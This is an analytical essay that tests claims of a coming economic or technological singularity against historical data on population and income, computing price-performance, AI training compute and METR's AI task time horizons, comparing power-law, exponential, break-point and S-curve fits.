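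Roodman avoided De Long's method. He set income at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, used Maddison's estimates for the years 1 and 1000, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population on a logarithmic scale. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population rises 42-fold in his series and income by only 17 per cent, so output is proportional to population raised to the power 1.04. The two are in effect one series over that period, so their agreement can't count as two pieces of evidence.

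The rule also reverses the direction of some historical changes. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400.

Random errors are less of a problem. Roodman multiplied each value by a factor based on its uncertainty, which made the oldest figures almost three times larger or smaller, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Kremer pointed out that such errors tend to hide a link between population and growth, but he was more worried that a theory had influenced the people who made the estimates. He thought that the main authors, McEvedy and Jones, had pictured population rising after great inventions and then levelling off. That would bias the estimates against Kremer's model and in favour of Hanson's.

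### What remains without the modern era

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel (2020) tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output (δ = 1) for most of history, up to the twentieth century. The modern era is crucial because growth before it was so slow and uneven.

Kremer's estimate depends heavily on the recent data in his table. If we repeat his unweighted regression using only the 21 intervals that end by 1500, the slope falls from 0.524 to 0.12, with a standard error of 0.11, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Weighting each interval by its length, as Kremer did in some of his regressions, gives a slope of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.12, so some link remains.

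The link between population and its growth rate comes mainly from the contrast between hunters and farmers. Population grew by 0.12 per cent a year from 1000 BCE to 1 CE, by 0.04 per cent from 1 to 1000 and by 0.09 per cent from 1000 to 1500. It rose more than eightfold over these 2,500 years, but its growth rate showed no lasting increase. A single jump from a very slow exponential to a faster one would produce the same positive slope, so the record before 1500 doesn't distinguish Kremer's law from Hanson's modes.

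Kremer anticipated part of this objection. He found that the link disappears in some shorter samples, and blamed disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. Averaged over longer periods, growth did rise, from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE to 0.073 per cent between 1 CE and 1600, although the second average includes the rapid growth of the sixteenth century.

Using other population estimates makes less difference than leaving out the modern era. Over their full length, three older data sets gave Kremer slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82. These data sets also include the modern era, so they do not answer the objection about earlier centuries.

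Roodman replied that Garfinkel's hypothesis was too precise because it fixed δ at 1. Rejecting that value leaves open any other positive exponent, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55, and any of them leads to a singularity if the law continues to hold. He also argued that the hypothesis was not precise enough because it lacked an explicit model of the noise, without which nobody can judge how well a curve fits noisy data. He found such a model in Kremer's paper but in almost none of the others. Both points are fair, but a better model of the noise cannot add information to the ancient figures, and an exponent of 0.55 is even harder than an exponent of 1 to distinguish from a few jumps between constant growth rates.

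### Signs in the modern economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming singularity in modern economic statistics, in a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021. His central question was whether information and computing can easily replace other inputs. If so, cheaper computing should have growing effects throughout the economy. Otherwise, the inputs that remain scarce will limit growth, however cheap computing becomes. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, reports that Nordhaus's tests tend to show that the singularity is not near.

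Kendiukhov also observes that Nordhaus treats any large acceleration of growth as a singularity, whether or not it would reach infinity at a definite date. This makes the tests easier to pass, so a negative result is stronger evidence against a nearby divergence than a positive one would have been for it. But a negative result only describes the economy at the time of the test, and the test would not detect a feedback loop that had not yet started.

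Newer work suggests that technology may not even grow exponentially. Philippon (2022) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. This pattern held across countries and periods. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate is 2 per cent at first and 1 per cent once it reaches 200. Constant yearly gains correspond to δ = −1 in the feedback equation.

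Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared the additive and exponential models using Bayesian statistics. They found the additive model more probable even when they gave it a low prior probability. Professional forecasts of productivity also agreed better with the additive model than with the exponential one. Neither paper tests a power-law divergence in total output, which also depends on how fast labour and capital grow. But Kremer's mechanism needs the growth rate of productivity to rise with population, and under the additive model's constant yearly gain, that rate falls.

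Philippon's model allows for sudden change. In the distant past, he finds several periods of linear growth, with larger yearly gains after some of the breaks between them. Another break could come, but the linear trend before it would not help predict its date.

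## Computing power

Valentin2026 proposed measuring computing power, which can mean four things that have grown at very different speeds. Performance per dollar, which has the longest record, is the number of calculations that a fixed sum buys. Installed capacity is the amount of computation all the world's machines could do at once. Training compute is the number of calculations used to make a single AI model. The proposal needs a fourth quantity, human and machine computation on one scale, which depends on how many calculations a person is assumed to perform.

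### A century of cheaper calculation

According to the computer scientist Jim Gray's 1999 lecture *What Next?*, performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, before transistors became dominant. It doubled every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

Gray's falling doubling times look like an approach to a singularity. Under a power law, the doubling time at the current growth rate is 0.693 × (t_c − t)/q, which falls linearly to zero at t_c. If we plot each of Gray's three doubling times at the middle of its period, the best-fit straight line reaches zero around 2000, within about a year of the lecture. A line through only the last two reaches zero around 2009.

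*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, and measures speed relative to a person calculating by hand. Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. The next table converts the paper's rates of price decline into doubling times for performance per dollar.

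| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Computing power barely improved until the Second World War, then improved very quickly. Nordhaus's test for a break in the trend put the break at 1944, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well. His figures also explain Gray's doubling time of 7.0 years. Averaged over 1890 to 1960, they give the same number, but the average combines 55 years of near standstill with 15 years of rapid growth. Gray's first curve therefore need not be an early stage of a smooth acceleration.

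One reason to doubt the break is that Nordhaus changed how he measured computing power at almost the same time. Until about 1944 he measured how fast a machine could add, and after that he used broader tests. But he also found that his index and the speed of addition grew at nearly the same rate between 1900 and 1978, so the change in method probably didn't create the break.

The doubling time of computing power lengthened for forty years after 1945, then dropped sharply. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. An analyst who split the record at 1980 would miss the slowdown and see only that growth accelerated from 37 to 64 per cent a year.

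### Six series and four curves

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is the most careful test of a power law on such data. It covers six series from a database that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Three measure performance: data stored per unit of volume, bandwidth, and calculations per second. The other three measure the same functions relative to cost. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century. Each series follows one function through several technologies. The storage data, for example, run from punched cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks.

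Nagy and colleagues kept only the points that set a new record, which spared them from tracking every mediocre machine. Koh and Magee had fitted an exponential to each series, but the leftover errors had a pattern: the trend was curved, and each error resembled its neighbours. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted the general power law in log space and let the errors be correlated, with the correlation fading as the gap in time grew. Their shape parameter λ is the feedback exponent δ with its sign reversed, so the exponential is the case λ = 0. (They use "hyperbolic" for any power law with a singularity.)

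In all six series, δ was significantly above zero, which rules out a single exponential. Each fit also gave a singularity date with a standard error, but the date depends so strongly on δ that the paper calls the errors "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

They then used the Bayesian information criterion to compare the power law with three other curves. The parameter counts in the table include two parameters for the errors.

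| Curve | Parameters | Singularity | Result over the six series |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 4 | no | rejected in all six |
| Double exponential | 5 | no | beats the power law in two |
| Power law | 5 | yes | beats two joined exponentials in one, bandwidth |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | 6 | no | beats the power law in five |

Nagy and colleagues noted that the three super-exponential curves had scores too close to rank. They also distrusted the best-scoring curve, because allowing for one change of trend gives no reason to expect that there won't be another. Their tests of two exponentials against one probably overstate the evidence for two, because the researchers also searched for the best break date. But the power-law test doesn't involve a break date, and it rejects the single exponential too.

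In a shorter, bolder text from the same year, *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue that futurists had neglected finite-time singularities because they took the infinity literally. Like Johansen and Sornette, Nagy et al. interpret the infinity as a sign of a coming change of regime. They mention that the power law beat the double exponential more often than not, but omit the joined exponentials, which had beaten the power law in five of six cases.

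The longer paper also proposes a mechanism in which an innovation needs many separate ingredients and is complete when the last one arrives. If the arrival times are independent, the time of the last one follows one of three standard distributions. Nagy and colleagues set the cost at any date equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that everything has arrived by then, so cost falls to zero as completion becomes certain. If every arrival time is spread evenly up to a deadline, performance (one divided by cost) grows hyperbolically as the deadline approaches. If the arrival times follow an exponential distribution, which has no deadline, performance grows exponentially. The singularity in this model therefore comes from assuming a latest possible date for every ingredient, and the paper has no independent evidence of such dates.

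### One technology or a succession of them

Many technology researchers still regard exponential progress as the rule. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a large body of work in which each technology's performance fluctuates randomly around an exponential trend. Magee had supplied the data for the 2011 paper, and Farmer, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote the study that Singh and colleagues rely on most.

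Both findings can be true if each technology improves exponentially and faster-improving technologies replace slower ones. Singh and colleagues define a technology as a function carried out with one recognisable body of knowledge, so they treat magnetic disks and optical disks as separate cases. Nagy and colleagues join them into one record, which would then be a series of exponentials, each steeper than the last.

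The random wandering weakens the statistical case against a single exponential. In a random walk, a lucky year permanently raises the series, whereas the errors in the 2011 model fade. Luck can therefore produce more curvature than that model allows, but it can't explain the wartime break. With typical shocks of 30 per cent a year, the average growth rates of two successive half-centuries would differ by about 6 percentage points. In Nordhaus's data, the rates before and after 1945 differ by more than 45 points.

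Singh and colleagues also report a problem for the feedback theory. In earlier work on 30 technologies, Magee found steady exponential improvement even where the number of patents was not growing exponentially. If more inventive effort made progress faster, the improvement rate should have depended on that effort.

### After 2005

In a power-law divergence the doubling time has to keep falling. It rose instead. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard benchmark scores and the prices of individual chips. Their table gives rates of decline as percentages on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so 19.5 per cent there means that a dollar buys 57 per cent more computation each year. Converted into doubling times, the results are:

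| Period | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The 21 years is an average over four benchmarks, and on one of them, the speed of single floating-point tasks, computation became more expensive. Without that benchmark the figure is about eight years. The sample also leans towards expensive servers. Still, the doubling time lengthened twice for ordinary processors and once for graphics processors, which people increasingly used for machine learning from about 2010. (Coyle and Hampton's summary says that the decline in cost slowed only after the mid-2010s, which is hard to square with their own estimates for 2005.)

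The first slowdown has a known physical cause. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without using more power. When this was no longer possible, heat prevented any further rise in clock speeds, and chip designers began putting several processors on each chip.

The double exponential fares no better. Kurzweil (2005), in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, fitted one to the twentieth-century record. His formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy is

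log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Under the formula, $1,000 would buy computation equal to that of the whole human race around 2049. The formula implies a rise of 6.3 orders of magnitude between 2000 and 2022. Coyle and Hampton found a rise of about two orders of magnitude for ordinary processors, and about 2.5 for a combined index that gives graphics processors a rapidly growing weight.

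The choice of machine accounts for some of the gap. Their index sets both kinds of chip to the same level in 2006, so it leaves out whatever a buyer gained by switching from one kind to the other. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* keeps that gain by plotting the best machine of each year. It updates Kurzweil's plot and argues that the trend continued essentially unabated to 2023, so that doubling times of two or three years are a poor guide to the future. But even the best machines seem to have fallen behind the formula. In late 2022 a leading graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost $1,600 and performed about 83 trillion standard operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, which is about a hundredth of what the formula requires. Counting the cruder eight-bit operations that AI systems can use narrows the gap to roughly a factor of ten.

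Growth in supercomputer speed slowed as well. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a revised working paper, Nordhaus (2017) thought that parallel machines had made up for slower progress in chips. Supercomputer speeds had risen by 82 per cent a year from 2007 to 2016, and he expected a machine with 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2017, although at that growth rate it would have taken until 2020. In May 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the Top500 list to pass that speed. The top speed grew by about 37 per cent a year between 2016 and late 2025.

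### What the world could store, send and compute

Performance per dollar leaves out how many machines people buy. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, added up the capacity of about 60 kinds of device from 1986 to 2007. Over the whole period, general-purpose computing grew by 58 per cent a year, two-way communication by 28 per cent and storage by 23 per cent. Their estimates for four separate years imply the following annual growth rates.

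| Quantity | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% |
| Storage | 29% | 19% | 27% |
| Two-way communication | 8% | 25% | 62% |

A commenter on Valentin2026's post interpreted the paper's graphs as showing exponential growth in computing and storage and faster-than-exponential growth in communication. The table supports this interpretation, but four dates are too few to rule out many other growth patterns.

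The commenter then tried to extend the communication trend. The graphs seemed to show a fortyfold rise between 2000 and 2007. If the doubling time halved every seven years, there would be two more fortyfold rises by 2014 and another four by 2021, or about nine orders of magnitude in all. That seemed too high to the commenter, whose own data use had grown by perhaps three to five orders of magnitude.

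A billionfold increase was far too much. Hilbert and López estimated two-way communication in 2007 at 65 exabytes, or 65 billion gigabytes. A billion times that, shared among eight billion people, is about two terabits per second each, continuously, enough to fill two thousand fast home connections per person. Cisco, which makes network equipment, estimated internet traffic at 2,000 gigabytes per second in 2007, nearly the same as Hilbert and López's total. In 2018 it forecast about 150,000 gigabytes per second for 2022, a 75-fold increase, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

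If the doubling time halves at regular intervals, computing power grows as a double exponential, which stays finite at every date. A power law with a finite-time singularity is more extreme. One that passes exactly through the figures for 1993, 2000 and 2007 has q close to 3 and diverges in 2010.

Communication had seemed a promising candidate for other reasons. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* reports that transmission speeds grew much faster than exponentially over two centuries, possibly hyperbolically, though extrapolating such trends gave different singularity dates. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* found that the logarithm of a related measure of cable performance grows exponentially, so the measure itself again follows a double exponential. Bandwidth was also the only series that Nagy and colleagues' power law fit better than two joined exponentials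 did.

Hilbert and López's total accelerated because internet traffic, which was growing fast, overtook telephone calls, which were growing slowly. The internet carried about 1 per cent of two-way communication in 1993, 51 per cent in 2000 and 97 per cent in 2007. Multiplying these shares by the totals shows that internet traffic grew more than 200-fold in the first seven years and less than 60-fold in the next seven, so its growth was slowing even as the total accelerated.

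### Multiplying and adding exponentials

Multiplying exponentials cannot produce a singularity. The commenter estimated installed capacity as spending on chips times the computation each dollar buys. If spending grows by 10 per cent a year and performance per dollar by 40 per cent, capacity grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54 every year. Gray writes that from 1985 hardware improved by 60 per cent a year and software by 40 per cent, which together more than doubled performance annually. The product grows faster than either factor, but still at a constant percentage rate.

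A sum of exponentials can mislead more easily, because its growth rate rises towards that of its fastest-growing part, as in Hanson's sum of growth modes. Suppose human computation grows by 1 per cent a year and machine computation by 50 per cent, both compounded continuously. When machines supply 1 per cent of the total, the total grows by 1.5 per cent a year. About 19 years later, machines supply 99 per cent and the total grows by 49.5 per cent a year, close to its limit of 50 per cent.

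A power law fitted while the growth rate is rising will still give a date for a singularity. The next table starts when machines supply 1 per cent of the total. For each point, it shows the power law that matches the total's growth rate and how fast that rate is rising.

| Machine share | Year | Growth rate of the total | Year of the false singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 5.9% | 8 |
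| 25% | 7.1 | 13% | 10 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 26% | 14 |
| 75% | 11.6 | 38% | 20 |
| 90% | 13.9 | 45% | 35 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 49.5% | 227 |

At the halfway point the matching exponent is 1.08, so the growth looks almost exactly hyperbolic. Fitting a longer record doesn't help. With perfect yearly measurements over the ten years up to the halfway point, the best power law in log space stays within about 2 per cent of the data on average. It puts the singularity eight months after the last measurement. On that date, the total is growing by 29 per cent a year.

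Nordhaus found the same behaviour in a model of consumption with two sectors, one of which improves quickly. If consumers readily switch to its products, consumption growth rises towards the faster sector's growth rate and stops there. He concluded that easy substitution by consumers cannot cause a singularity.

Plotting human and machine computation separately can show why growth in the total speeds up. If each grows exponentially, the total's growth rate rises only because machines overtake people as the main source of computation. If the growth rate of machine computation is itself rising, that may need a further explanation.

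### People and machines on one scale

Valentin2026 suggested that a person might count as about as much computing power as a smartphone, and that fitting the data could give the exact ratio. The fit would then determine when the bend appears. In the example above, counting a person as a thousand times more computing power delays the handover by 14 years.

Published estimates of how much machine computing equals one person's differ by far more than a factor of a thousand. Nordhaus's unit of computing is one person calculating by hand. By that measure, machines had far more computing power than humanity by 1986, when Hilbert and López's estimate comes to tens of thousands of instructions per second for every person alive. Kurzweil rates a brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and Nordhaus's later paper puts current estimates around 10¹⁸. At 10¹⁶ per person, the world's population in 2007 had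 ten million times the computing power of its general-purpose computers.

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated that the total capacity of all AI chips was equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022. The total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so all AI chips together could perform roughly 1.5 × 10²². If a human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, the world's 8 billion people perform 8 × 10²⁵, over five thousand times as many as the chips.

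On this scale the combined total is still growing about as fast as world population. If the chips kept up their pace, they would match humanity's computing power in about 2033, and the combined series would bend sharply upwards in the years before. Fitting a power law to it around 2031 would give an imminent singularity. With 10¹⁸ per brain, the same would happen about four years later. Neither date is a prediction of what the machines could do by then.

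### Training compute and the break around 2010

Training compute has grown fastest of all, and its growth rate rose sharply around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the compute used for notable models doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, later estimated that compute had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010.

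Either a break or a power law could produce these two doubling times. After a break, the doubling time should stay near six months, whereas under a power law it should keep falling. The earlier period runs from about 1952 to 2010 and the later one from 2010 to 2022, so their midpoints, 1981 and 2016, are 35 years apart. A fall from 20 months to six over that time is 0.4 months a year, and at that rate the doubling time should reach zero in 2031.

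The training compute of three large models provides a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5 × 10²⁶.

| Interval | Doubling time, power law | Doubling time, break | Doubling time, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3.7 months | 6 months | 5.6 months |
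| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 2.6 months | 6 months | 6.1 months |

The model with a break fits clearly best of the three. Companies seldom disclose these figures, but even if the last interval's increase were twice as large as estimated, the doubling time would be five months, still nearly double what the power law requires. Because the models were hand-picked and the break date was chosen after seeing the data, the comparison is weak evidence that growth is exactly exponential, but it is much better evidence against a singularity in 2031.

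The break also has a plausible cause. Training compute is the product of spending on chips, the computation per dollar and how efficiently developers use that computation. Around 2010 researchers began to train models on graphics processors, and large companies then started paying for much bigger runs. When a factor that had hardly been growing starts to grow exponentially, the growth rate of the product jumps once and then stays at its new level.

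### Money, heat and time

Money will probably limit training compute first. Graphics processors gave about 21 per cent more computation per dollar each year after 2015, which covers only a small part of the fourfold or fivefold annual rise in training compute, so larger budgets have had to supply much of the rest. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. At that pace, a single run would cost 1 per cent of the world's annual output around 2035.

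Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson, who observed in 2004 that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years and called the trend Moore's Second Law. They also note that quantum mechanics limits how fast any physical system can carry out operations.

Electricity supply would limit growth sooner. The chips that Epoch AI counts would draw more than ten gigawatts at full load. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and computation per watt rises 40 per cent a year, demand for power would grow 2.4-fold a year and exceed the world's current electricity generation by the end of 2032.

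These limits would also stop an exponential, but later than they would stop a power law. The generation time, which Ord recommends tracking directly, is also unlikely to approach zero. Faster computers can shorten the time it takes to design a new chip, but its makers still have to build factories and power stations, which takes years.

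## The length of tasks that AI systems complete

Computing power is an input to AI systems, but most forecasters care about the output. The best-known measure of output is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike a test score, which cannot pass 100 per cent, a time horizon has no upper limit and could in principle diverge. In 2025, "just learning" fitted a power law to METR's time horizons and got a singularity on 15 November 2026, two days after von Foerster's date.

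### How METR derives a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed experts on a collection of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and found that the horizon at 50 per cent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The current collection has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable human times for 29 per cent of the tasks, and an expert supplies the length instead. Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

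METR then fits a curve to each system's results. The probability of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 1 hour and β = 1, for example, a system completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. Finally, METR plots log h against the release dates of the leading systems. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate h, so nothing in the method forces the points onto the straight line of an exponential.

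Growth in the horizon has sped up. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of long tasks in the collection from 14 to 31 and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days using the old tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. That would be exponential growth with a temporary speed-up, which has no singularity.

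### The power law of 2025

The five singularity dates in just learning's post, one for each exponent q from 1 to 5, lie about half a year apart. The author went no higher than q = 3, partly by analogy with physics and partly because an AI system that can do month-long tasks with 80 per cent success should be able to do any cognitive task, so the singularity should follow within a few months of that mark. The gap is already 3.6 months with q = 3 and almost a year with q = 5.

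The author credited this premise to Nikola Jurkovic of METR, who replied that he had not meant it. Jurkovic had extrapolated the 80 per cent horizon to at least a month by the end of the decade, and his belief that AI would match people generally by then was a separate judgement. Without the one-month argument, the physics analogy was the only reason left to keep q below 40, the value at which the fit was best and the power law is almost an exponential.

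In the original comparison, the exponential had a total squared error of 1.29, about six times the 0.209 of the power law with q = 2. The commenter gjm traced this to the mismatch between raw values and logarithms. When gjm fitted both curves to the raw values, the exponential's error fell to 0.107, about half that of the power law. When the curves were fitted to the logarithms, the power law's error was about 6.9 and the exponential's was again much lower. The author acknowledged the mistake and wrote that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far.

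Three of the five dates have now passed. The post also gave the time between each curve's one-month mark and its singularity, so readers can reconstruct the curves and compare them with later measurements. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. The next table makes this comparison for two of the power laws and gjm's exponential, which all used data up to August 2025. The horizons are in hours, with METR's 95 per cent intervals in brackets where available.

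| AI system | Date used | Power law, q = 2 | Power law, q = 3 | Exponential | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 21 | 10 | 5.6 | 12 (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 1 April 2026 | 140 | 19 | 7.4 | at least 16 (8.5 to 55) |

The curve with q = 1 reached its singularity on 6 November 2025 and failed immediately. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of only 4 hours and 50 minutes according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The curve with q = 2 was already far too high by the spring, before its singularity on 6 May 2026. It implied a horizon of about 140 hours for Mythos Preview, but the upper end of the interval in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* is 55 hours.

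The curve with q = 3, however, came closer than the exponential in every row. The correction was right about the data of August 2025, but the curve that did worse in that comparison gave better forecasts for the next eight months. Other forecasters also underestimated progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

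This success is weaker evidence for a power law than it looks. METR re-estimated its horizons in January 2026, so the last two rows are not on quite the same scale as the data that just learning used. A steeper exponential also predicts the later horizons well. If the horizon starts at Opus 4.5's value and doubles every 89 days, the rate METR published before Opus 4.6 came out, it reaches 8.5 hours on the second date and 13 on the third, both well inside METR's intervals.

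The two curves separate only later. With q = 3, the horizon passes a working month on 27 July 2026, a working year of 2,000 hours in late September, and infinity on 15 November. This third date has failed as well. Five days after it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results. METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of the company's own research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks differ from METR's, but an infinite horizon on them would require at least 50 per cent success at every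 length.

### Other curves through the same record

In February, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyzed the results on individual tasks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Moss let difficulty vary among tasks of the same length, which METR treats as equally hard. He then tried four assumptions about how ability changes over time.

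In the linear version, ability rises in a straight line and the time horizon grows exponentially. In the quadratic version, ability rises at an increasing rate. In the power-law version, ability is a power of the time elapsed, so the time horizon can grow faster or slower than exponentially, but it has no singularity. In the saturating version, ability levels off. All four fitted the existing results about equally well, and their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about six points, but their forecasts differ by years. The dates below are for 50 per cent success. Some forecasters associate a task length of 125 years with fully automated programming.

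| Path of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years | 95 per cent interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power of elapsed time | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | none |

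Moss also tried a model with a finite-time singularity. The data hardly changed his prior probabilities for the singularity's date. Someone who expected a singularity in the 2030s would still expect it then after seeing the data, and so, within reason, would someone who expected it in the 2050s.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. Moss then added the older systems. The four scores came even closer together, within about three points, but the older results produced a visible kink, consistent with a break in the trend, that no single smooth curve followed well.

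A comparison by information criterion was just as indecisive. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from early 2026, gives the exponential a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45 for METR's 50 per cent horizon. These weights measure the relative support for each curve. The author left out the two oldest systems and warned that the result is sensitive to such choices.

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that growth might instead be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, and its inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, falls on 6 June 2025. They meant to show that a plateau was plausible, not to make a firm forecast. An S-curve that starts from zero reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best systems of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of between one and a half and two hours, so the ceiling must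 be three to four hours. Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling when the paper appeared, and Opus 4.6 then reached about three times it.

Their two-part model of basic ability and reasoning is harder to dismiss. It has inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then levels off. Within this model, S-curves had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for exponentials. These errors were calculated from raw minutes, so they depend mostly on the last few systems. METR's November results are evidence against a plateau in the second half of 2026, at least on tasks that a program can score.

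Ge and colleagues also offer a proof that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential. However, the growth rate falls steadily in the middle stretch of their proof, because the growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and a plain S-curve's growth rate always falls. The theorem therefore cannot explain the faster growth since 2024, but the fitted model can, because it multiplies basic ability by one plus an S-curve, and this factor stays near one until reasoning takes off.

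### Doublings that keep getting shorter

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a singularity into the timelines behind its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In one version of its model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The durations form a geometric series, whose sum is

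4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, and the horizon follows a power law that diverges at the end of that period. After n doublings, the horizon is 2^n times its starting value and the time left is 40 × 0.9^n months, so the divergence exponent is q = log 2 / log(1/0.9), or about 6.6.

A critic writing as titotal objected that on such a curve the present ability of AI hardly affects the outcome. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes four months, a system that can manage one-hour tasks and one that can manage only one-second tasks both reach an infinite horizon after 40 months. The one-second system reaches a horizon of one working month only 13 months after the other, although it starts almost 12 doublings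 behind. Under exponential growth with a four-month doubling time, it would get there nearly four years later.

This is a strong objection to using the curve as a forecast, since the measurements that should matter most drop out, but it does not show that the curve is false. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.5 had one of 4.8 hours in November 2025, 32 months later. If the current doubling time is four months and each earlier doubling took longer by the same proportion, this increase should have taken 37 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, it should have taken 25. Shrinking doubling times therefore fit this period better than a constant four-month doubling time, but so would a change from a slower exponential to a faster one.

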